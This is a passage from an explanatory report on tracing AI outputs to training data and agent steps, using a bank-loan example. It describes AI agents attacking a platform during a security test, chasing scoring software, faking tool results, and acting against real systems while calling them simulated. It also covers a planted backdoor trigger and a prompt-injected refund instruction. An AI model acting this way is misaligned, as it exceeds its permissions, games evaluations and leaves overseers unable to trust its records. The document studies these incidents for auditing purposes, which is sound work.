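Part of the gap comes from software, because SOURCE and MAGIC were timed in a different library, Bergson, whose version of full EK-FAC took ten times as long on GPT-2 as dattri-LLM's. Even so, a task with only 65,536 training tokens was too large for MAGIC on a single chip once the model had 1.5 billion parameters.

### Who can run these methods

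Nearly all of these methods need the model's parameters and the complete training data, and some also need records that exist only if the developer kept them.

| Method | What the analyst needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Final parameters, training data | A gradient for every passage, repeated for each batch of outputs unless saved |
| TRAK, LoGra | Final parameters, training data | A gradient for every passage once, then storage |
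| TracIn, SOURCE | Saved checkpoints, learning rates, training data | Gradients at several checkpoints |
| Datamodels | Training code and data | Many training runs |
| MAGIC | Training code and data, starting parameters, order of examples | About one training run per output |
| Bidirectional steps | Final parameters, training data | Two passes over the data per output |
| OLMoTrace | Training data | An index once, then seconds per output |

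As with circuit tracing, only the supplier of a closed model can run these methods. Analysts can download an open-weight model, but the methods also require its training data, which many developers have not published. Analysts can instead run the calculation on a public collection that probably overlaps with the real training data, as Choe and colleagues did for Llama 3. Such a search might find an influential type of document, but it can't establish that the developer used a particular document or rule out a more influential one outside the collection.

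The bank's position is much better if it fine-tuned an open-weight model itself. If it used 20,000 past loan files of about 2,000 tokens each, it would have 80,000 sequences of 512 tokens, which dattri-LLM could process in about 16 minutes at the speed measured for a 7-billion-parameter model. The bank could then look for groups of old decisions that made the model sensitive to postcodes, such as those from one branch, and repeat the fine-tuning without them. The result would apply only to the bank's own data. If the model had already learned to associate certain postcodes with bad debts during its original training, that part of the explanation would have to come from the supplier.

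## Testing whether a training-data attribution is right

Suppose an expert witness uses influence scores to argue that 5,000 old loan decisions in the training data raised the model's probability of refusing the applicant from 0.30 to 0.90. The scores come from a formula that relies on several approximations, and another expert may have used a different formula and blamed different files. Of the four main tests researchers have, retraining and the tail-patch test check the claim itself, while the linear datamodeling score and planted documents check only how well the expert's method works in general.

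### Retraining without the named examples

The most direct test is to remove the 5,000 decisions, retrain the model and see whether it still refuses. The tester should also remove 5,000 files at random in a separate training run, because any change to the data shifts the output slightly.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, applied this test to Qwen3-8B, a language model they had fine-tuned on 5,000 school science questions. They planted a trigger in 500 of these by marking the question "Review Set", adding a note about a "calibration protocol", and giving a wrong answer. The model then gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions with the trigger. Retraining without the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest reduced the rate to 5.3%, and retraining without the planted examples themselves reduced it to 5.0%. Three other methods, including TRAK,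 found few of the planted examples, and retraining without the examples they selected left the rate near its original level.

If the refusal disappears when the model is retrained without the 5,000 decisions, they were jointly necessary for it under that training procedure. Not every decision necessarily mattered, because the refusal might have depended on only a tenth of them. If the refusal persists, the decisions may still have contributed, because other files could have taught the model the same thing. Testing each set of examples requires one training run, or several if the tester repeats it with different seeds, so a bank can afford the test only for its own fine-tuning.

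### Predicting many retrained models

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts the results of many removals. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, retrains the model on each subset and records the output. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in it:

LDS = rank correlation, over subsets S, between Σ score(i) for i in S and f(model trained on S)

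The tester then averages this over many outputs. Two runs on the same subset give different models, so the recorded outputs are noisy. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes averaging several runs per subset, for example five, as common practice. With 100 subsets, five runs each would require 500 training runs, although the same runs can be used for any number of outputs.

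Random variation between training runs can make a good attribution method score poorly. Suppose the variance between runs on the same subset is four times the variance of the real differences between subsets. Even perfect predictions would then correlate at 1/√(1 + 4) = 0.45 with single runs, and at 1/√(1 + 4/5) = 0.75 with averages of five runs.

A high LDS shows that a method estimates the combined effect of many examples well, but it is weak evidence about any one document, whose effect is a tiny part of each total. The test also rarely covers the case where a repeated fact is missing from the training data, because if ten documents state the fact, a random half of the data has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of excluding all ten.

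### One more training step

In the tail-patch test, the tester gives the finished model one extra training step on a passage that the attribution method ranked highly, then measures whether the disputed output has become more likely. This takes only seconds per passage on a small model, so the tester can check a long list.

Passing the test shows that another training step on the passage pushes the model towards the output now. It doesn't show that the passage did so during the original training, or that the output would have been different without it. The true source can also fail the test, because if the model already predicts every word of a document with near certainty, another training step on it changes very little.

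### Planting documents

The tester can also train a model on invented facts and check whether a method finds the documents that state them. The tester knows the right answers, and fine-tuning is enough, so the test takes far less compute than hundreds of full training runs. But a pass applies only to that model and corpus, and the test can't check the attribution of an output that already exists, because the facts must be planted before the model produces the output.

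The results also depend on how the tester builds the corpus. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that earlier benchmarks contradicted each other, with simple keyword search beating the gradient methods on some and losing on others. Those benchmarks differed in many ways, so the team built one that let them change one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 50 invented facts, such as the value a new function always returns. For each fact stated in N documents, they measured what share of those documents appeared among a method's N highest-ranked documents.

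With one document per fact, TRAK scored about 0.9 and EK-FAC 0.70. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's score fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's to 0.45. Adding documents that copied the format of the test question but described other functions lowered TRAK's score to nearly zero. Keyword search did well throughout because the function's unusual name appeared in both the question and the right documents.

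The gradient methods were missing evidence that was plainly in the text. A document's score averages over all its words, although only a few of them state the fact. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a word the probability p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds is −log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the word that states the fact counts for only 1% of what it would count for under the log-odds. The better the model has learned the fact, the less weight its source gets.

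Yu's team switched to the log-odds and kept only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. For one gradient method on one fine-tuned model, this raised the score from 0.01 to 1.00. They then ran a retraining test on an existing benchmark of real facts, averaging over eight seeds. Removing the documents EK-FAC ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 30% before the change and 46% after it. The main set of attribution runs took about 2,400 GPU-hours, so even this less demanding kind of test needs a lot of compute.

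### Which counterfactual the score describes

A score can disagree with retraining and still be an accurate estimate of something else. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the finished ones.
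- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- Developers stop training early, so part of the change after removing an example comes only from training for longer.
- The formula follows a straight line where the true path bends.
- Software solves the formula's equations only approximately.

The last two are real errors, and for most networks they were at least ten times smaller than the others. The first three arise because influence functions estimate a different quantity, which Bae's team call the proximal Bregman response function. For removing example z, it is the set of parameters θ that minimises

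(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ*‖²

where θ* are the finished parameters and Dᵢ measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the finished model's. For the loan model, this describes what would happen if it partly forgot one old decision while changing as little as possible otherwise.

Li, Zhao and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They used a clothing-photograph classifier simple enough that they could accurately compute the effects of different changes, so the rankings disagreed almost entirely because of the choice of question. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

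| Two ways of asking which examples mattered | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an example, or changing its weight very slightly | 0.98 | 99% |
| Removing an example, or changing its weight a lot | 0.77 | 89% |
| One extra training step, or five | 0.96 | 98% |
| One extra training step, or re-optimising the model | 0.04 | 52% |
| Effect on the loss, or on the logit of the answer | 0.41 | 70% |

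In a small neural network, even removal and reweighting gave nearly unrelated rankings (correlations of −0.05 and 0.06). The tail-patch test uses one training step rather than re-optimisation, so a list of documents could pass it and still predict the effects of retraining poorly.

The choice of output matters for language models too. In another experiment, the team gave 500 training examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation that did not match the question. Scores based on the answer token detected the wrong answers well (0.64 to 0.94, where guessing gives 0.10), while scores based on the explanation's words were barely better than guessing. For detecting the mismatched explanations, scores based on the explanation's words worked better. Analysing the word "refuse" may therefore lead to different files than analysing the whole refusal letter, so the expert has to specify which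 one she analysed.

### When one document's effect is smaller than the noise

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how the distribution of outputs across training runs depends on the data, rather than estimating an example's effect on the average model or on one particular model. They found examples that change this distribution a great deal without necessarily changing its average. Suppose the model refuses an applicant with probability 0.5 in every run, but after one file is removed, the probability is 0.2 in half the runs and 0.8 in the other half. The average effect is zero, but the applicant's probability of being refused by any particular model changes by 0.3.

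More often, the noise hides the effect. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), pairs of image classifiers trained on the same data with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5% of predictions. Holding some of the randomness constant doesn't necessarily help. Across 4,000 runs of one classifier, changing only the starting parameters produced almost as much variation in accuracy (a standard deviation of 0.158%) as changing every source of randomness (0.160%).

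*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominates the scores of single training examples. On a small set of handwritten digits, the p-value for the effect of removing one example was 0.025 with a two-layer network and 0.786 with a larger one. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if removing the example actually made no difference, so 0.786 is no evidence of an effect.

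We can estimate how many runs the loan case would need. The 5,000 decisions together changed the log-probability of refusal by 1.09, or about 0.00022 each. Suppose the same log-probability varies between seeds with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. For an effect δ to be twice its standard error, the tester needs

n = 8σ²/δ²

training runs with the example and as many without it. For one decision, that is about 1.7 million of each. A claim that a single file caused the refusal is then practically untestable by comparing averages.

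A method can also become more stable without becoming more accurate. For example, a method that always gave every file the same score would be perfectly stable but couldn't show which files mattered. *f-INE* (2025) measures influence with a statistical test that allows for training randomness, and its scores varied 64% less across three seeds than those of LESS, an established gradient method. That stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the scores are more accurate.

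### Errors that remain when the run is fixed

MAGIC and other methods that follow the path of training avoid most of the noise between seeds by studying only the run that produced the model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested some of these methods in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They left an example out of one training step, replayed all the later steps and compared the actual effect with the predicted one.

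The largest avoidable error came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which scales each parameter's steps according to its recent gradients. When Deng's team rewrote the formula for AdamW, its rank correlation with the real effects rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 on GPT-2, depending on the learning rate. On Llama 3.2-1B it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. Hardware rounding errors were small by comparison.

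Most of the remaining error comes from approximating with a straight line, and it grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps left. In small image classifiers, the corrected method almost perfectly ranked the examples that the model used just before training ended. Scores for the bank's last fine-tuning files are therefore likely to be more reliable than scores for its first ones. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. In those classifiers, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, so an expert could use a similar formula to flag her least reliable scores.

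Their test leaves an example out of only one training step. If the bank trained on each file three times, a but-for test would have to remove all three uses, because repeated uses can mask one another's effects, just as duplicate documents can.

### Relevant documents and influential documents

A training document can look relevant to an output without having caused it, yet people tend to judge a list of influential documents by how relevant they look. In the trigger experiment, another 500 training examples carried the same "calibration protocol" note but were marked "Practice Set" and had correct answers, so they taught the model to answer correctly. A method based on similarity between the model's internal states still ranked 21% of these examples in its top tenth, about twice as many as random selection would.

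In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on the full corpus, and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that had a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun or both halves of a fact like "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". The team kept the test questions that only the full-corpus model got right, then checked how many of the ten sentences ranked highest by the attribution method had the property.

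| What the model had learned | Best share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negation | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

On average, sentences with the property scored higher than others in most settings, but the ranked list for a single question was much less reliable. Keyword search found every reflexive pronoun, because words like "himself" are easy to search for, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts. The team had the computing power for only one seed and ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences.

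For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris without France, and only 19% named both. The attributions may still be right, because a model trained on many mentions of Paris may output "Paris" for that reason alone. The retraining results support this possibility. By the paper's figures, the full model correctly produced roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported well, and the model retrained after the removal failed on only 261 of those. The filter may have missed some sentences, but the model could often produce a fact without its obvious source.

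About 22% of the top sentences were artefacts, fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team blames a common adjustment that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

Other researchers define the task as finding supporting documents. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles and asked questions about them. They also wrote an "anti-document" for each article, which kept the topic and much of the wording but deleted or changed the facts needed for the answers. The best ordinary text search put a correct source in the top ten for 37.3% of answers, and the paper's own ranking model did so for 52.2%. The ranking model's success rate was 77.2% for plain questions and 17.7% for indirect ones.

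The ranking model learned from thousands of answers with known sources, which nobody has for a real training corpus. The benchmark also counts anti-documents as wrong. But the models were trained on the articles' variants, and an anti-document might have affected an answer it does not support. The paper warns that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim". A publisher could use the ranking to decide which articles to investigate, but would need another test to show that one of them affected the answer.

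### Picking the method that suits the case

Attribution methods from different families often rank training documents differently, so the choice of method matters. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, and shared words. They fine-tuned 35 models and used each method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used text embeddings and the other used shared words.

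Even these figures may overstate how well the methods predict each other. The prediction rule fits a separate weight for each case, and a negative weight reverses a ranking, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would count as predicting each other perfectly.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try different methods until one supports their claim. In the trigger experiment, Li, Zhao and colleagues combined four gradient methods with four ways of measuring the output, and the 16 combinations scored from 0.09, which is no better than guessing, to 0.87. A supplier who wants to hide the source of a behaviour could run all 16 privately, submit one of the worst and truthfully describe it as a published method.

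A court can make this harder by requiring each expert to fix the method, the output and the candidate documents before seeing any scores, and to disclose every other analysis they ran. It could also ask each expert to plant a few documents in a copy of the fine-tuning data and show that their method finds them. For circuits, Mahale proposes running every defensible analysis and reporting how many agree. That would work here too, but it would cost much more.

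### Whether groups are steadier

Defenders of these methods can reply that nobody needs to attribute an output to a single document, and that scores for a whole archive or branch are more reliable. The arithmetic partly supports them. With the same noise as before, removing all 5,000 loan decisions has an effect of 1.09, while the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.14, so one pair of runs would be enough to detect that effect.

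Adding up scores also cancels some errors. Suppose each decision's score has an independent error of 0.002, about ten times its true effect. Errors in the total grow only with the square root of the number of decisions, so for 5,000 decisions the error would be 0.002 × √5,000 = 0.14, against a true total of about 1. The total would be useful even though the individual scores were nearly worthless. Removal experiments are consistent with this. When Li, Zhao and colleagues deleted mislabelled images from a training set, the results were unstable if they removed the top 1% and steadier at 5% or 10%.

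But this works only if someone defines the group before looking at the scores. If none of the bank's 20,000 files had any effect and the expert picked the 5,000 with the highest scores, the errors in those scores alone would add up to about 12.7, more than ten times the real effect in the example. Defining the group by branch, date or publisher avoids this problem, although an interested party can still choose among many possible boundaries.

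Adding up scores across a group does not cancel errors that all go in the same direction. If a formula assumes the wrong optimiser and halves every score, it also halves the total. The error from the linear approximation grows with the size of the group. If two archives report the same facts, removing only one may barely change the output because the other remains, as can happen with two documents.

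For groups of training examples, then, retraining gives better evidence than a sum of scores. The bank could repeat the fine-tuning with eight seeds, leaving out one branch's decisions, and compare the refusal rates with those from eight runs on the full data and eight runs that leave out the same number of randomly chosen files. If the applicant's probability of refusal falls only when that branch's decisions are missing, the bank has good evidence that they mattered as a group, but it still could not tell her which of them mattered.

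## Finding the decisive step in an agent's run

A single model call works from a fixed prompt, parameters and training data, but an agent creates much of its own input as it runs. Suppose the bank now uses an agent that retrieves the lending policy, orders a credit report, writes an assessment and calls a tool that records the decision. This sequence of steps is the agent's trajectory. If the agent retrieved an outdated policy and then refused the applicant, the bank will want to know whether the retrieval caused the refusal.

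The obvious test is to change the retrieval and let the agent continue from there, but the new outcome mixes the direct effect of the changed retrieval with the changes it causes in later steps and with new random variation at each of those steps. A model given a different policy will write a different assessment, and it may order another report or ask for more documents.

### Three measures of a step's effect

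Mahale separates these influences with three measures. Each one keeps everything before step k as it was and redraws step k many times, which means asking the same model to decide again in the same situation. The measures differ in what happens afterwards. If y is the outcome of the recorded run and E[Y] the average outcome of the reruns, then

total effect, fresh randomness = E[Y | k redrawn, later steps decide again with new random numbers] − y

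total effect, fixed randomness = E[Y | k redrawn, later steps decide again with their original random numbers] − y

direct effect = E[Y | k redrawn, later steps repeat their recorded actions] − y

Subtracting the direct effect from the fixed-randomness effect leaves the mediated effect, which is the influence step k had by changing later steps. For example, an old policy could affect the decision directly if the final program reads an income threshold from it, and indirectly if the policy leads the model to write a harsher assessment.

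### A chain with a known answer

To compare the measures, Mahale built an artificial chain of four steps in which every action is 0 or 1. Two idle steps, A and B, pick 0 or 1 at random and affect nothing. Between them comes a retrieval, which also picks 0 or 1 with equal probability. The last step is a tool call. It copies the retrieval's action if its random number is below 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is

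Y = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call

In the recorded run, the retrieval was 1 and the tool call's random number was 0.77, so the tool call was also 1 and y = 1.

| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, fixed randomness | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle step A | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Idle step B | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
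| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing idle step A also redraws every step after it, including the retrieval. The retrieval then comes out as 0 half the time, and the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Step A therefore scores −0.50, the same as the retrieval, even though it did nothing. Mahale proved that the two scores are equal on every run of the chain, so more reruns would not distinguish the two steps.

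With fixed randomness, the retrieval keeps its original random number when step A changes, so it stays at 1 and step A scores 0. When the analyst redraws the retrieval, the tool call keeps its random number, 0.77, and copies whatever the retrieval does. The outcome is then 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the retrieval scores −0.50. If the analyst makes the tool call repeat its recorded action, the outcome is 1 or 0.5, and the retrieval's direct effect is −0.25.

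### Why a score of zero does not clear a step

On about one run in ten, the tool call's random number is above 0.9 and the tool call takes the opposite value from the retrieval. The outcome is then 0.5 whether the retrieval is 0 or 1. The retrieval has a direct effect of size 0.25 on these runs, but its total effect is exactly zero with either kind of randomness because its two routes to the outcome cancel out.

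The cancellation is exact only because both routes have a weight of 0.5. With weights of 0.6 for the retrieval and 0.4 for the tool call, the retrieval would still score only −0.10 on these runs, compared with −0.50 on the others. An auditor who saw one such run could easily dismiss the retrieval as a minor influence. Mahale proposes recording the original random numbers so that a reader can tell a cancellation from a step that had no effect.

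A step can also score zero because it always makes the same choice. If the loan agent retrieves the same out-of-date policy every time, redrawing the retrieval changes nothing, however much the old policy mattered. Mahale therefore wants every zero reported with the share of redraws in which the action changed. If that share is also zero, the analyst has not measured the step's influence and has to insert the current policy by hand to measure it.

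The direct effect also has a weakness, because its estimate can depend on a sequence of events that would seldom occur. When the redrawn retrieval is 0, the measure still holds the tool call at 1, although in the real system the tool call would then be 1 only one time in ten.

Converting effects into percentages is also risky. A retrieved document might support approval directly but cause a later checking step to raise a flag. In a variant of the chain with two such opposing routes, the direct effect is −0.10, the mediated effect is +0.40 and the total is +0.30. The mediated route then accounts for 133% of the total. This is why Mahale's logging specification includes the direction of each effect.

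Even holding the randomness fixed is hard with a real language model, because the same random number may select a different token once the earlier text has changed. Mahale simulated pairs of probability distributions that differed by 18%, so no method of pairing the draws could make them agree more than 82% of the time. Reusing the random number made them agree between 0.4% and 63% of the time, with the lowest rates for large vocabularies. Sorting the tokens by probability reduced agreement in some simulations and raised it in others.

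### Where the outcome became inevitable

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, had already published software that redraws steps with fresh randomness. In one example, a customer-support agent receives a message containing the hidden instruction to "issue a full refund". The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. Shah argues against blaming the tool call, because it only carried out a decision the agent had made one step earlier.

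Shah knew that fresh randomness gives idle early steps a large score, so the software estimates each step's effect with a confidence interval and picks the last step whose interval excludes zero. This step is the point of commitment, after which deciding again would no longer have saved the run.

On Mahale's chain, Shah's rule picked the tool call in all 60 runs, while the retrieval had the largest fixed-randomness effect in 52. In the other eight, the tool call must have reversed the retrieval, since only then does the retrieval score zero and leave the tool call with the largest effect. Shah's rule identifies where the outcome became inevitable, which would help a bank decide where to put a final human check. The fixed-randomness measure identifies which step's own action made the difference, which is more useful for deciding what to repair. It also addresses the claim of an applicant who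 says she was denied the loan because of the old policy.

The step the rule picks can also depend on how many reruns the analyst runs. The tool call's effect of −0.05 comes entirely from the one redraw in ten that reverses its action. An effect of that size reaches twice its standard error only after about 36 redraws. With only ten, the rule could easily have passed over the tool call and chosen an earlier step. At 36 redraws per step, an agent with 20 steps needs 720 partial reruns to explain one decision.

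Neither approach works well when two steps cause a failure only in combination. Suppose the agent refuses the applicant only if it both retrieves the old policy and misreads her credit report. Correcting either step would reverse the refusal, so each looks fully responsible. Shah's software can divide responsibility between the steps using Shapley values. In one constructed example, a bad outcome required two errors, each with a probability of 0.3 on a redraw. Redrawing both steps cut the probability of the bad outcome from 1 to 0.3² = 0.09, a drop of 0.91. The software attributed 0.44 and 0.45 of this drop to the two steps, and about zero to a third, irrelevant step.

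All these results come from artificial chains whose answers the researchers knew in advance, and Shah's demonstrations used imitation tools with no real side effects. Mahale planned to test on a live, regulated pipeline whether the steps that monitoring tools highlight, such as the longest step or the last action, have the largest effects. No such pipeline was available, so Mahale published the plan without running the test. We therefore don't know how often cancellation would mislead an auditor of a real loan agent.

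### Finding the mistake by reading the record

In most work on failed agents, an engineer, or more often a language model acting as a judge, reads the transcript and picks the step where the run went wrong. This is much cheaper than rerunning the agent, and it can be done after the original model is no longer available.

The best-known test of this approach is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* defines an error as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later actions to fit, would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Shah's rule picks the latest step that still mattered, so the two methods could pick different steps in the same run even if both worked perfectly.

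Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. The best automatic method for each task identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. On logs from a mature, hand-built system, the best step-level score was 8.77%. The models in that study, such as OpenAI's o1, are now well out of date, but Shah still gave about 14% as the best step-level result in June 2026.

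The labels are also opinions, since the experts read the logs without rerunning the agents. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such opinions by experiment. They gave two open-weight agents 150 programming tasks and studied 107 of the failed runs. They restarted an agent many times from intermediate points in a run to estimate its probability of success after each step. They then asked four frontier models to mark the first mistake. The agent's probability of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps. Only 7 of 188 answers identified the step that the restarts showed to be decisive.

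The judges may have been less wrong than this suggests. If an agent makes the same mistake every time it reaches step 5, its probability of success is already low at step 4 and does not fall further when the mistake happens. A judge who marks step 5 has found a real error that doesn't appear in the curve. But restarting from a judge's choice did not help, while restarting from the point the experiment identified raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57.

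The alternative is to replace the mistake with the correct action. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction makes the run succeed when the same agents continue from there. This is closer to the usual legal question of what would have happened if someone had acted properly, but it requires the analyst to know the proper action. That is easy to determine when the mistake was using an out-of-date policy, but difficult when it was a judgment about whether an applicant's explanation of her arrears was convincing.

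The results of such corrections have been fairly encouraging. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports that in a large fraction of failed runs, only one to three steps were causally responsible. An investigator can therefore often use a judge to shortlist steps and limit the resource-intensive reruns to those. Newer methods also give the judge more guidance. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has the judge check whether the agent later repaired an early error and whether the error was still active when the run failed. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), AgentRx first has a model write rules that a correct run should satisfy, then checks every step against them.

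### METR's inquiry: reading at scale

Two investigations in the summer of 2026 show how this works when the stakes are high. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what the agents did and why (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

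The team's evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents look for the action that wrote each one. They found it for 93, and at least the likely author for six of the others. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts had contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, and METR substantially revised its account after OpenAI supplied the larger set. At least 96 transcripts also contained tool results that the agents had faked. These fakes were small and obvious tests, but they mean that an investigator can't assume an agent's transcript is an accurate record of what it did.

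To find out why agents joined the attack, the team had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed interest in the software that would score their test, 89 showed interest in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 25 had an assignment from another agent. Understanding the scoring software seemed to be the main motive for about 60%.

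These figures count the reasons agents wrote down. They do not show that an agent would have stayed out of the attack without the incentive the scorer created. The team could have tested this by rerunning agents without that incentive, but OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from research use after the incident. A provider investigating a serious incident under Article 73(6) of the AI Act should therefore keep the model available for investigators to run, along with the transcripts.

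METR called its answers preliminary and was less confident in them than in its understanding of simpler incidents, even though the analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the team relied on AI agents that made errors, and it had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the team could not rule out that it had lied.

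### Anthropic's inquiry: editing the record and rerunning

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had acted against real companies' systems during security tests. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access. In July, Anthropic had said the models acted this way because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this on their written reasoning, which repeatedly described the targets as simulated. In September, it withdrew the explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own statements.

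The company had meanwhile rerun its models from chosen points in the transcripts after editing what they saw. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. If that belief caused its actions, evidence that the systems were real should have made it act this way less often. When such evidence was added at one decision point, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

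| Model | Edit to the transcript | Reruns that continued without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Evidence that the systems were real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted targets, just before the model's next turn | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Internal research model | Company details changed to look fictitious | 94.5% | 100% |
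| Claude Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |

The belief still mattered. When a single added line stated outright that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never carried out its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so the assumption that mattered in its case was about permission.

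The research model's result shows that a cause can be necessary but far from sufficient. In the real incident, this model stopped after it recognised a company's name. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when the details looked fictitious. If we take those frequencies at face value, the formula from the opening section gives a probability of necessity of 1, meaning the model would not have stopped without signs that the company was real. But it usually continued even with those signs. Someone who read only the original transcript would probably conclude that the model reliably stops when it recognises a real company.

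Anthropic nevertheless trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than these experiments, because researchers have the most experience interpreting that kind of evidence. This preference is hard to accept for questions about causes. The July explanation came from written reasoning, and other studies have found that models often leave out what influenced them. Follow-up answers also varied with how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told its answers were private, and in 13% otherwise.

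Anthropic has good reasons to be cautious about its reruns. A Claude model imitated the replies of outside systems, and another model graded the results. Each rerun also kept the earlier part of the transcript, so a model may have continued a harmful plan partly because it had already started one. The fading effect of the reminder suggests that this happened. The comparisons in the table are therefore evidence about what could have changed the model's course at that point, not about why it took that course. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in the rates themselves, which is reassuring because effects are measured by comparing conditions.

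Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. For Mythos 5, this text showed signs of realism in 19% of the actions where the model called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning. The company considered this only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state, because such tools can produce false text.

None of this explains how the models came to behave this way. Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. It found mild examples, but they did not become more common during training, and it could not identify a single root cause. METR's inquiry at OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the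 misbehaviour, and that a full inquiry of this kind could take weeks or months.

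## Choosing a model whose outputs are easier to attribute

METR and Anthropic were trying to explain models that had not been designed to be explainable. The bank can avoid part of that problem by choosing a system whose design makes its decisions easier to attribute, though such systems are usually less accurate or can do fewer kinds of tasks.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for such systems. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or whose workings the owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one output in ten.

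An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different facts from the model. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores and said they depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with it. The same mistake could make a loan model that uses only income appear to use the postcode.

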